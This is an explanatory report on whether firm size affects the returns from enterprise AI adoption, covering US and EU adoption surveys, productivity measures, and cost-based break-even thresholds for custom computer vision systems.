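# Does firm size determine returns from enterprise AI adoption? Evidence on scale thresholds, proprietary data and productivity gains

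## What would it mean for firm size to determine the returns from AI?

Enterprise AI adoption is the use of artificial intelligence by businesses in their own work, such as drafting documents, writing software, answering customers and forecasting demand. Researchers in the United States and Europe find that large firms adopt AI more often than small ones, and some find that large adopters also gain more from it. Size itself may not produce the difference, because large firms may also be better managed, better financed or more common in the industries that suit AI. Size determines the return only if a firm that grew, and changed in no other way, would get more out of the same technology.

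Economists usually measure firm size by the number of employees, but their cutoffs differ. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 750 finance executives at American companies, defines large firms as those with at least 500 employees. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a study of European firms, defines large firms as those with more than 250 employees and small firms as those with 10 to 49. A company with 300 employees is therefore large in the European study but small in the American one.

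### Four claims

Someone who says that large firms benefit more from AI may mean any of four things:

- Adoption: large firms are more likely to use AI at all.
- Returns: a large firm that uses AI gains more from it than a small firm that uses it.
- Fixed costs: the large adopter gains more because it spreads the cost of setting up AI over more work.
- Data: the large adopter gains more because it holds more or better data for the AI to work with.

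The claims about fixed costs and data are meant to explain a difference in returns between large and small firms, so they assume that the difference exists. Either could also explain why large firms adopt more AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that, among technology firms, heavier users of AI have more employees. It suggests four reasons: large firms spread upfront costs over more revenue, hold more extensive data, can afford failed experiments and face more pressure from competitors. These reasons interpret a correlation, and the study did not test them against one another.

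A difference in adoption can easily pass for a difference in returns. Suppose that 45% of large firms and 24% of small firms use AI, the shares that Aldasoro and colleagues give for their two size groups. Suppose also that every adopter, whatever its size, gains a hypothetical 4% in productivity and that non-adopters gain nothing. The average gain in each group is the adoption rate multiplied by the gain per adopter:

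- Large firms: 0.45 × 4% = 1.8%
- Small firms: 0.24 × 4% = 0.96%

Large firms as a group gain almost twice as much, although size has no effect on the return to adopting. The same arithmetic can hide an advantage for small firms. If small adopters gained 7.5% and large adopters 4%, the average gain across adopters and non-adopters would be 1.8% in both groups.

Real figures also depend on which firms are counted. Baslandze and colleagues use executives' answers to calculate how much AI raised revenue per employee in 2025. Across all firms, including those that had not invested in AI, the gain was about 0.8% in finance and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. Among investing firms only, sector averages ranged from 0.8% to 1.5%. Firms that had not invested may also have gained something, since some of them use free AI tools or AI features inside other software.

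Adoption is also a crude yes-or-no measure, and it can favour large firms simply because they have more teams. If every ten-person team had the same independent 5% chance of using AI, a firm with one team would have a 5% chance of counting as an adopter. A firm with 50 teams would have a 92% chance, because one team is enough, yet the share of its workers using AI would be no higher on average. Researchers therefore also look at intensity of use, which is how much AI an adopting firm uses or pays for, usually per employee. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses account records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that OpenAI sells to organisations, to count messages, generated text and weekly users per employee. Total use grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. About half of that growth came from organisations that already had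 the product, so a count of adopters would miss it.

### Measures of return

Researchers use "return" for at least four quantities. Labour productivity is output or revenue per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, and people often treat it as a measure of efficiency. Revenue is what a firm takes in from sales, and profit is what remains after expenses. Profit margin is profit as a share of revenue.

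Baslandze and colleagues connect the two productivity measures with a standard formula, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α). Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is TFP and α is capital's share of income, which they set between 0.20 and 0.40 depending on the sector. It follows that

growth in output per worker = α × growth in capital per worker + growth in TFP.

A firm can therefore raise labour productivity by giving each worker more equipment, with no gain in TFP. In their survey, extra capital per worker accounts for only about 15% of the labour productivity gain from AI, partly because firms book most AI subscriptions as running expenses rather than capital. Because they measure output by revenue, their TFP figure can also rise when AI lets a firm charge higher prices or spend less on the goods and services it buys in.

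An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. A firm with ten employees takes in $1,000,000 a year and spends $900,000. It starts using AI, and its revenue and expenses each rise by $40,000. In one version, the extra expense is the yearly cost of new equipment, which raises the firm's capital by 10%. In the other, it pays for an eleventh employee and capital stays the same. The TFP row uses α = 0.30.

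| | Before AI | AI and new equipment | AI and an eleventh employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000,000 | $1,040,000 | $1,040,000 |
| Expenses | $900,000 | $940,000 | $940,000 |
| Profit | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit margin | 10% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Revenue per employee | $100,000 | $104,000 | $94,545 |
| Change in TFP | | +1.1% | −2.7% |

In both versions, revenue grows by 4% and profit does not change, but labour productivity rises by 4% in one and falls by more than 5% in the other. AI would therefore look like a success to a researcher who measured only sales, even though an owner who looked only at profit would see no effect.

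Studies link AI use to higher revenue at small firms and higher profit margins at some large ones. The JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026) follows about 124,000 small businesses through their bank transactions and compares firms that pay for AI month after month with firms that only tried it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more* that the regular users took in about $47,000 more in their first year and spent about $31,000 more, while their margins stayed largely unchanged. For large companies, Yu and colleagues had a language model score each S&P 500 firm's annual reports from 2016 to 2025 on a five-point scale of AI adoption. Firms outside the technology sector with AI deep in their operations had profit margins 12.6 percentage points higher than firms with little or no AI, after allowing for fixed differences between firms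 and for changes common to all firms in a year. Revenue per employee showed no significant link with adoption. The margin figure deserves caution because very few firms outside technology reached the top score, and profitable firms may be better able to pay for AI.

The measured gain also depends on the method. When Baslandze and colleagues asked executives directly how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025, the average answer was 1.8%. When they calculated the increase from the same executives' estimates of AI's effect on revenue and employment, they got 0.6%. They think the gap reflects improvements that have not yet turned into sales.

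Percentages and dollar amounts also give different impressions of who benefits. The $47,000 is about 4% of the $1.2 million in annual revenue that the average business in that group had been making. The same percentage gain at a company with $1.2 billion in revenue would be $47 million, a thousand times as much. If the small firm gained 8% and the large one 2%, the small firm would be catching up in relative size, but the dollar gap between them would still widen.

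Percentage gains show whether large firms are pulling away, because firms that all grow at the same rate keep the same market shares. To judge whether AI was worth buying, a firm needs the gain in dollars, which has to cover the cost. Comparisons of AI spending also depend on the measure used. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median large firm expected to spend $300,000 on AI in 2026 and the median small firm $12,500, yet small firms spend somewhat more per employee.

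### Fixed and marginal cost

A fixed cost, such as the cost of collecting data, training a model or connecting it to the firm's software, does not grow with the amount of work the AI system does. The marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of work, mostly computing time. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes AI as capital with substantial fixed development costs and low marginal costs, since a developer can offer a trained model to millions of users at little extra cost.

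With fixed cost F, marginal cost c and volume Q, the average cost per task is F/Q + c. If a system costs $200,000 a year to build and maintain, plus 10 cents per task, a firm with 10,000 tasks a year pays $20.10 per task. At one million tasks the cost falls to 30 cents, and at ten million to 12 cents. The average cost falls quickly at first, but beyond some volume, further growth hardly reduces it. The system's minimum viable scale is the volume at which it costs the same per task as the human labour it replaces.

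The formula uses the number of tasks, not employees, and headcount is a poor proxy for task volume in some industries. A payments company with 40 people may check more transactions in a day than a construction group with 4,000 handles in a year.

Fixed costs also affect adoption and returns differently. If AI costs $50,000 a year whatever the firm's size, a firm with $1 million in revenue needs a gain worth 5% of revenue to break even, while a firm with $100 million needs 0.05%. Small firms will then adopt only where they expect a large gain, while large firms will adopt for small gains too. Among adopters, small firms could therefore show larger percentage gains before subtracting the cost of the AI. Fixed costs are thus a fairly strong reason to expect more adoption by large firms, but their predicted effect on returns depends on whether researchers have deducted that cost.

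Costs can also grow with size. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of generative AI in American banks, models the cost of adoption as

C = c₀ + c₁ × S^φ + c₂ × complexity,

where S is the bank's size in total assets and c₀ is the fixed part, such as software licences. The middle term covers moving data and joining up systems, and the last reflects an organisation that years of mergers have made more complicated. In this model the middle term dominates for large banks, because they run many old systems that do not fit together. Dividing the cost by S shows what is at stake. The fixed part per dollar of assets always shrinks as a bank grows, but the middle part grows whenever φ is greater than 1. Whether large banks have the advantage then depends on numbers that the form of the equation does not settle, and firms with fewer old systems may face a different equation altogether.

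### Three ways to get AI

A firm's fixed cost depends on how it gets the technology. If it trains a model from scratch, it has to gather the data, pay for the computing and employ people with the skills to do it, and it spends nearly all of that money before the model does any useful work. Very few firms train a foundation model, which is a large general model trained once and then used for many tasks, but a manufacturer might train a small model that only spots faults in its own products.

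Fine-tuning takes a model that someone else has trained and trains it further on examples of a particular task, such as an insurer's past claims. The firm avoids the cost of teaching the model language or vision in general, but it still has to prepare the examples and check the results.

The third way is to rent, which the industry calls AI-as-a-service. One provider builds the system, and many firms pay to use it, either through a subscription for each employee or through an API, which lets a firm's own software send requests to the system for a fee per request. A small part of each payment covers the provider's fixed cost, so the advantage of scale in building the model belongs to the provider. The customer still pays to train staff and fit the tool into its work.

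Renting or buying a finished product has been the common route for some time. According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence in enterprises*, 53% of the EU businesses that used AI in 2021 bought ready-to-use commercial software or systems. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI adoption and capital spending in most of their comparisons, and they think this is because most firms, even in the S&P 500, buy AI as a service. Many firms combine the routes. In a smaller follow-up survey of 183 responses by Baslandze and colleagues, large firms expected to put 55% of their 2026 AI budgets into subscriptions, services and training, 31% into developing or customising their own systems and 13% into hardware. For small firms the shares were 64%, 24% and 7%.

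The distinction helps to separate the fixed-cost explanation from the data explanation. Two firms that rent the same model at the same price per request face almost the same cost for each task, so a large gap in their returns would need another cause. One candidate is proprietary data, which a firm holds and its rivals and AI suppliers do not. Such data could make the model's answers more useful without making them cheaper. Larger firms do not necessarily have more valuable data. A laboratory with twelve employees and thirty years of test results may hold records that no large competitor can buy.

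## How does AI adoption differ between small and large firms?

In the newest official figures, the largest firms are less than twice as likely as the smallest to use AI in the United States, and about three times as likely in Europe. Part of this difference is because the statistical offices define AI use differently and leave out different firms.

### Adoption rates by size

The US Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotating groups of 200,000, one group every two weeks. Since November 2025 it has asked whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions" during the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by number of employees, the share was 32%, which means that the average adopter had about twice as many employees as the average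 non-adopter. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI.

Adoption rates had risen by the autumn. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, used an AI model to average the Census Bureau's six latest survey rounds, the last of which covered the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
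| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI adoption varies little with firm size below about 50 employees and rises with size above that. The four smallest groups lie within three percentage points of one another, and firms with one to four employees are slightly ahead of those with five to 19. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, had already noticed in the 2025 data that the smallest firms adopt more than their size would suggest. One likely reason is that young firms are active users of AI and are also more likely to be small.

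The newest overall adoption figure is 25.0%, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, took from a December note by Goldman Sachs. On 19 October, following an executive order, the Census Bureau began asking businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term used to be artificial intelligence. The 25.0% probably reflects the new wording, and it is not yet clear whether businesses answer both versions the same way.

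European statistical offices leave out firms with fewer than ten employees, which are the great majority of American firms. They also ask about particular technologies, such as data mining, text generation and workflow automation. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. Eurostat's figures for that year show that about 17% of small firms (10 to 49 employees) and more than half of large ones (250 or more) used it. In Ireland, where the overall rate was almost the same, the national statistics office (CSO) found that 17.2% of small firms, 28.6% of medium-sized ones and 57.7% of large ones used AI. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that smaller firms trailed larger ones in AI adoption in every European country she considered between 2021 and 2025.

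No EU-wide figure for 2026 is out yet, but Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports that 37% of German firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26% a year earlier, so the 2025 European rates are probably well out of date. Location can matter as much as size, and in 2025 the share of firms using AI ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

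The steeper European gradient may partly reflect differences in the survey questions. The European survey lists several technologies, so a firm has several chances to say yes, which adds to the head start that large firms get from having more teams. The American survey asks one general question about the last two weeks, and the person answering may not know what every department does.

### Why surveys disagree

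For late 2025, Allen sets three American estimates side by side:

- 18% of firms had adopted AI, according to the Census Bureau.
- 41% of workers used generative AI at work, according to a household survey, the Real-Time Population Survey.
- 78% of the workforce was employed at firms that had adopted AI, according to the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions executives.

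These are answers to different questions. The first counts firms, the second counts people, and the third counts firms by the size of their workforce. Most firms are tiny and most workers are not in them. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ 26.6% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56.2%. With the October rates from the table, and 23% as a round figure for all firms below 50 employees, the two averages are:

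- By firm: 0.95 × 23% + 0.026 × 27.9% + 0.015 × 33.5% + 0.009 × 40.7% ≈ 23%
- By employment: 0.266 × 23% + 0.076 × 27.9% + 0.097 × 33.5% + 0.562 × 40.7% ≈ 34%

Both numbers come from the same firms' answers. The first is close to the adoption rate for very small firms, and the second depends heavily on the rate for the largest.

Allen thinks the estimates diverge mainly because the surveys differ in whom they cover and count. That explanation is weaker for the two surveys of firms. When Bonney and colleagues weight the Census answers by employment, the estimate rises from 18% to 32%. The executives' figure from almost the same months is 78%, which leaves a gap of 46 points due to other causes.

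Survey estimates of AI adoption differ partly because of how the questions are worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails. When it broadened the question, the reported share in manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%. The smaller size groups had similar rates under the old question, but Allen finds a stronger link between size and adoption under the new one. Even now, he suggests, businesses may take the Census question to mean substantial use, whereas executives in other surveys may count any use at all. Executives may also feel some pressure to report that their firms use AI. The Census survey may understate adoption because about one in ten respondents say they do not know.

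Estimates of adoption vary with how AI use is defined and which firms are counted. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports a European Commission survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms use AI or "algorithmic management", which is software that helps managers schedule, monitor or assign work. Most of these firms described their use as limited and experimental. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026, but that figure appears to come from customers of Ramp, a business payments company, who may not be representative of American firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed executives in four countries, puts adoption at 69%.

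Workers also use AI at firms that have not adopted it. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. Some firms had only one kind of use. The 23% is probably too low. Weighted by employment, it becomes 41%, so firms with 41% of the workforce knew of AI use among their staff. In the household survey, 35% of all workers said they had used generative AI at work in the previous week. If both figures were right, and all the users worked at those firms, about 86% of the staff there would have to be weekly users. The two surveys do not cover exactly the same workers, but it seems more likely that many firms are unaware of their employees' AI use. If managers of large firms know less about this than an owner with four employees, surveys of firms understate AI use most among the largest firms.

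### How much adopters use

Chatterji and colleagues matched ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the financial records of US public companies, drew a random sample of the matches and obtained usage data for 417 companies. The median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the 11,784 public companies without an account.

They then estimated how a company's probability of adopting ChatGPT Enterprise in fiscal year 2024 or 2025 varied with its revenue the year before, controlling for broad industry and year. Companies in the top quarter of their industry by revenue were 7.2 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest, and those in the top 5% were 11.3 points more likely. The true gaps are probably wider because, to protect commercial information, the researchers kept only a sample of adopters but all non-adopters, which lowers every adoption rate in their data.

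Among adopters, the relation reverses. Chatterji and colleagues' estimates, which again control for industry and several financial measures, imply that a company with twice as many employees generates roughly 37% less text per employee. The share of its employees who use ChatGPT in a given week is also about two to four percentage points lower. They found no relation between company size and the number of messages per active user.

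This pattern could arise partly because a large company counts as an adopter even if it buys licences for its head office and none for its warehouses. It may also use other suppliers or build its own tools, and OpenAI's records do not cover that use. The finding still fits the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, in which small firms spent somewhat more on AI per employee.

Among companies of the same size, those that had spent more per employee on research, or on selling and administration, in the years up to 2021 were more likely to adopt AI. The link with selling and administration was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded technology and other research-heavy industries. The researchers use this spending as a rough measure of organisational know-how, which may be part of what large companies bring to AI.

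This evidence covers public companies in the United States, and even a small public company is large compared with most businesses. Chatterji and colleagues warn that the relation between size and adoption could be steeper, flatter or differently shaped among private firms. They also cannot see whether a firm counted as a non-adopter uses a rival's product, which probably makes adopters and non-adopters look more alike than they are. All five authors worked on the study as OpenAI employees or paid contractors.

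### Small businesses that pay for AI

For firms too small to appear in such data, JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) measures adoption from payment records. It covers 4.6 million small businesses with Chase accounts between 2019 and 2025, and counts a business as an adopter if it has ever paid for one of more than 500 AI services. By that measure, adoption rose from 5.2% in January 2023 to 17.7% at the end of 2025.

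The 17.7% almost matches the Census Bureau's rate for the same time, but partly by coincidence. The Chase figure includes a business that paid for one month in 2023 and then stopped, but not one that uses only a free chatbot. The Chase sample also includes businesses with no employees, which the Census Bureau's size groups leave out.

Newer firms adopted AI much earlier in their lives than older ones had. Of the businesses founded in 2019, 1.2% paid for AI when they started, compared with 6.5% of those founded in 2025. The 2019 group took 77 months to reach 10% adoption and the 2025 group took about six, which JPMorganChase describes as almost 13 times faster. That comparison overstates the difference between them. Every group founded from 2019 to 2025 reached 10% at about the same time, in or close to 2025, because cheap generative AI became available to all of them at once. Even so, firms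 a few months old had caught up with firms that had had years to make a first payment.

Having employees mattered more for AI adoption than having revenue. In December 2025, 26.1% of businesses with employees had adopted AI, compared with 15.3% of those without. Among businesses with less than $250,000 in annual revenue, the shares were 27.6% and 14.3%. These low-revenue employers were 2.2 points ahead of other employers. JPMorganChase suggests that sole owners are held back more by a lack of time and skills than by a lack of money. The low cost of AI subscriptions supports this explanation. Businesses that first paid for AI in 2024 typically started at $20 a month, and by 2025 about 63% of paying firms spent $40 a month or less. Many small adopters have therefore bought little more than one or two subscriptions.

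### Is the gap narrowing?

The gap in AI adoption between large and small firms has widened in percentage points, but the ratio between their adoption rates has fallen in some data and stayed about the same in others. The gap and the ratio can move in opposite directions because adoption starts near zero. For example, if adoption rises from 5% to 30% among small firms and from 10% to 50% among large ones, the gap grows from 5 points to 20 while the ratio falls from 2 to 1.7. If both groups eventually approach 100%, the gap in points will shrink too.

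In the Chase data too, the gap in AI adoption between small businesses with and without employees widened in percentage points while the ratio fell. In January 2023, 9.6% of those with employees and 4.0% of those without had adopted AI, a gap of 5.6 points and a ratio of 2.4. By December 2025 the gap was 10.8 points and the ratio 1.7. The same seems to have happened in the EU between large firms and all firms with at least ten employees. Inzonex's *EU AI adoption by enterprise size*, which relays Eurostat data, puts adoption in 2024 at 41.2% for large firms and 13.5% for all firms, a gap of about 28 points and a ratio of 3.1. In 2025, with large firms above 50% and all firms at 20%, the gap was more than 30 points but the ratio was below 3.

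The American series is harder to interpret because of changes in the question's wording, but the gap between larger and smaller firms widened under both the old and the broader question. Under the old question, AI use was between 3% and 5% in every size group in late 2023 and ranged from roughly 7% to 13% across the groups by September 2025. Under the broader question, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones.

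Since then small firms have gained about as many percentage points as large ones. The rate for firms with 250 or more employees rose from 37% in the spring to 40.7% in October, according to Willison, while the rate for firms with one to four employees rose from just under 20% to 23.3%. These gains are proportionally much larger for the small firms, although the October figures are averages over six rounds and the spring ones are not. The smallest firms were still well below the roughly 30% that the largest had reached in February. According to Lichtenberg, more than half of businesses with over 250 employees expect to be using AI within six months, and growth has recently slowed among those with fewer than ten.

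## How large must a firm be before building its own AI system pays?

Building an AI system pays when the labour it saves is worth more than the cost of building, maintaining and running it. Researchers at MIT and IBM estimated this threshold for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. Most American firms were far too small to reach it at 2022 and 2023 prices. By the researchers' figures, a bakery using cameras to check its ingredients would need about 150 bakers to cover the cost of the engineers alone.

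### The break-even formula

Setting the system's average cost per task, F/Q + c, equal to a worker's cost per task, h, gives the minimum viable scale:

Q* = F / (h − c).

In the earlier example, the system costs $200,000 a year plus 10 cents per task. If a worker costs $2.10 per task, the system saves $2 on each task, so the firm breaks even at 100,000 tasks a year.

Official statistics count workers and wages, not tasks, so researchers usually express the threshold as a number of workers. They also have to allow for time, because a system lasts several years and a dollar saved in year five is worth less than a dollar today. They therefore convert every cost and saving to its present value, which is what it is worth at the start. The threshold becomes

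n* = F / (s − c),

where F is the present value of everything that does not depend on the number of workers, s is the present value of the pay that the system saves per worker, and c is the present value of running the system in place of that worker. Here n* counts only the people who do the task.

### What a custom vision system costs

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated the cost of automating 414 visual tasks in the American economy, such as reading medical scans and inspecting goods at the end of an assembly line. They assume that a system lasts five years, so their total runs over years t = 0 to 4:

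Cost = E + D + T + Σ (M + kD) / 1.05^t + Σ (R + kT) / (1.05 × 1.22)^t

E is the engineering work to build the system, D is the data, T is the computation for training, M is a year's maintenance, k is the number of retrainings a year, and R is a year's running cost.

The engineering figures come from one IBM project. Six IBM engineers, at $40,000 a month each, worked for six months with four of the client's own engineers, at a total cost of $1,765,000. Maintenance took about a third of the client engineers' time and cost $242,840 a year. Svanberg and colleagues also consider a "bare-bones" system, which assumes that an existing model needs little adaptation and that data and computation are free. Two engineers build it for $165,000 and maintain it for $122,840 a year.

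Data is the cost that varies most from task to task. The firm fine-tunes a general vision model on labelled images of its own task, and in the formula that Svanberg and colleagues use, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many images. If 92% accuracy took 10,000 images, 96% would take 3.2 million. They asked people familiar with each job how often a worker could err and still count as qualified, and how hard it would be to collect images and record the right answers. The required accuracy averaged about 92%, and the estimated price of one labelled image ranged from nothing to about $21.

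Training computation costs almost nothing in this model. At the assumed price of $0.34 an hour for a cloud graphics chip, 50 passes through 10,000 images would cost about one cent.

Retraining costs more, and it is needed because the system loses accuracy as the world comes to differ from the original images. Svanberg and colleagues assume that the firm retrains once a year, using as much data each time as in the original training. Over five years, the firm's total data cost is therefore about 5.5 times the original cost in present value.

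The running cost is the price of chip time for as many hours as people would have spent on the task. This deliberately overestimates the cost, since one chip can process about 14,000 images a second. Even so, the running cost is low, at about $0.40 an hour after allowing for idle time.

Svanberg and colleagues discount later costs and savings at 5% a year. They divide computing costs by a further 1.22 for each year that passes, because chips get cheaper. They do not discount the first year.

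### The bakery

Svanberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small bakery. Its five bakers earn $48,000 each, and checking ingredients for spoilage makes up about 6% of their work, so the task costs roughly $14,000 a year in wages. They conclude that a vision system would cost far more than it saved. Their figures also show how many bakers would be enough:

- Wages are 69% of what an American employer spends on a worker, so one baker costs $48,000 / 0.69 = $69,565 a year.
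- Checking ingredients accounts for 6% of that, or $4,174 a year.
- Over five years, discounted at 5%, this is worth 4.546 × $4,174 = $18,974.

| | Bare-bones system | Full engineering cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $165,000 | $1,765,000 |
| Maintenance per year | $122,840 | $242,840 |
| Present value over five years | $723,425 | $2,868,939 |
| Saving per baker | $18,974 | $18,974 |
| Break-even number of bakers | 39 | 152 |

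The checking done by the five bakers is worth about $95,000 over five years, less than a seventh of the cost of the cheapest system.

The table leaves out the costs of data and computation. Running the system costs $48 a year per baker, which raises the higher threshold only from 152 to 153. Data can raise it much more. At a hypothetical $1 per image, 10,000 images and their yearly replacements would add three bakers to the threshold, but the 3.2 million images needed for 96% accuracy would add more than 940. *The Economic Advantage of Computer Vision Over Human Labor* (Svanberg, 2023), an earlier version of the research, identified data as the main driver of development costs for the same reason.

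The threshold is inversely proportional to what the task costs the firm per worker. If checking ingredients took 12% of a baker's time instead of 6%, or if bakers earned twice as much, 76 bakers would cover the full engineering cost.

Svanberg and colleagues had no data on the mix of jobs inside each firm, so they needed another assumption to convert 152 bakers into a firm size. They assumed that a firm with one site has ten occupations of equal size and that the number of occupations rises with the fourth root of the number of sites. Under that rule, 152 bakers would mean 1,520 employees at a single site, or 3,040 spread over 16 sites. A specialised firm can pass the threshold with far fewer employees than a diversified one. An industrial bakery in which half the staff are bakers would need only 304.

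### How much visual work is worth automating

Svanberg and colleagues found that visual tasks account for 1.6% of pay in American businesses outside farming. Applying the same comparison to every task and firm size, they found that firms could profitably automate 23% of that, or about 0.4% of all pay. Visual tasks are part of 36% of jobs, and 8% of jobs include one worth automating.

Very large firms account for most of the 23%. The median American employee works at a firm with 500 to 749 employees, where almost no visual task would be profitable to automate. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. A firm the size of Walmart, with 1.6 million employees in the United States, could profitably automate about 85%.

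Each tenfold cut in the cost of a system makes only a limited additional share of visual work worth automating, because that work is split into many small pieces. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that some tasks at some firms would not justify even a $1,000 system, while others would justify spending more than $100 million. Doubling the value of the system's work relative to the worker's raises the share worth automating only from 23% to 30%.

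Sharing a system across firms, as AI-as-a-service does, has a much larger effect. If one system did a given task for the whole economy, 88% of the pay for visual work would be worth automating. Most of that gain appears once a system serves a single industry group, a category about as narrow as bakeries and tortilla makers.

Svanberg and colleagues doubt that providers can reach that scale quickly. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find tumours in ultrasound images, although official job descriptions treat both as one task. Winning over thousands of firms also costs money, and firms may refuse to share the images a provider needs. If the scale of shared systems grew by 5% a year, automating all the profitable work would take decades, while at 20% a year much of it would be automated within ten years. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, in which some of the same researchers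 summarise the model, also links the economics of customisation to the scale providers can reach and how well the system must perform.

### What has changed since 2023

The wages in these calculations are from 2022 and the cloud prices are from April 2023, but the engineering figures are older. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, treat them as early 2018 prices and raise them by 21.5% to 2024 levels, which gives about $2.14 million to build the system and $295,000 a year to maintain it. With bakers' wages unchanged, this would raise the threshold from 152 to 184.

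Other costs have fallen. Chips have become cheaper, but computation was such a small part of the original total that this hardly changes the threshold. Engineering and data costs have fallen more, because AI coding tools now write much of the software that such a project needs and general models can interpret many kinds of image without fine-tuning. Svanberg and colleagues expected progress in foundation models to slow down, but it has not.

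Sensitivity tests give a rough idea of how lower costs would change the result. Cutting the full engineering cost to a fifth would reduce the bakery's threshold from 152 bakers to 31. Across the economy, changing any one cost assumption in this way raised the share of pay for visual tasks worth automating to 33% at most. A bare-bones system with free data and computation raised it to 49%, which would still leave about half of the work with people. A firm would still have to install the cameras, connect the system to its other software and check that it works.

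Some tasks will also keep needing fine-tuning. One manufacturer that Svanberg and colleagues studied wanted to identify its spare parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. A supplier of general models is unlikely to have enough pictures of those parts, so the firm's own data can matter here.

### Automating part of a task

In the model of Svanberg and colleagues, a firm either replaces people on a task or leaves the task alone. Li and colleagues add a middle course in which the system does some of the visual work and people do the rest. They write the cost of a task as

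[δ(1 − r) + (1 − δ)] × labour cost + cost of the system,

where δ is the visual part of the task and r is the share of that part that the AI takes over. A truck driver inspecting a vehicle also listens to the engine and feels the tyres, and a camera saves none of that time.

To calculate r, Li and colleagues treat visual work as a reduction in uncertainty. Sorting an item into one of two equally likely categories starts with an uncertainty of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Suppose the job tolerates a remaining uncertainty of 0.10 and the AI alone gets it down to 0.25. The AI has then removed 0.44 of the 0.59 that must be removed, so r is about 75% and people do the remaining quarter. This calculation assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person resolves. They support this assumption with psychology experiments on reaction times, reading and simple choices, which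 are very different from a day's work in a factory.

A firm that wants a higher r has to pay for a better model, and the price follows a scaling law, a regular relation between a model's performance and the resources put into it. Li and colleagues estimated one for fine-tuning. They took a vision model that had learned 500 kinds of object and trained it further on new ones, varying the number of categories, the number of images and the size of the model across 80 combinations. The resulting curve has the form

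loss = (α/D^a + β/T^b + σ/M^c + G) × e^k,

where D is the number of images, T the number of training steps and M the size of the model. The loss measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the right answers, and the remaining letters are constants that depend on the number of categories. With ten categories, a is 0.14, so ten times as many images shrink the data term by only 28%.

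They compare two example systems, and their default prices imply what each would cost over five years.

| | Smaller system | Larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Model parameters | 250,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Cost over five years | $3.8 million | $23.3 million |
| Labour saved, 2 categories | 80% | 91% |
| Labour saved, 500 categories | 35% | 75% |

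For a task with two categories, the smaller system pays for itself once the visual labour is worth about $4.8 million over five years, or roughly 250 of the bakers above if all their checking is visual. The larger system saves another 11 percentage points of the labour but costs $19.4 million more, so it is the better choice only when the labour is worth more than about $180 million, or some 9,600 bakers. Between those sizes, a firm does best to have the AI do most of the checking and people do the rest.

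Computation makes up most of the larger system's cost, and the estimate of that cost is unreliable. Li and colleagues list the chip's speed as 4 trillion operations an hour, but their source, Svanberg and colleagues, gives 4 trillion a second. If computation costs less than Li and colleagues assume, firms would move to the larger system much sooner.

Across all visual tasks, they found that firms acting alone could profitably automate 10.8% of the pay for visual work, 8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation. More than 99.99% of individual firms would automate nothing. The share rises to 96.7% with one system per industry group and 99.6% with one for the whole economy, nearly all of it full automation. The simplicity of a task also matters. With systems shared within industry groups, airport security screeners could hand over nearly all of their visual work, which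 takes 24% of their time, but zoologists, who may have to tell apart 250 or more species, could hand over less than half of theirs.

### Fitting the model to actual adoption

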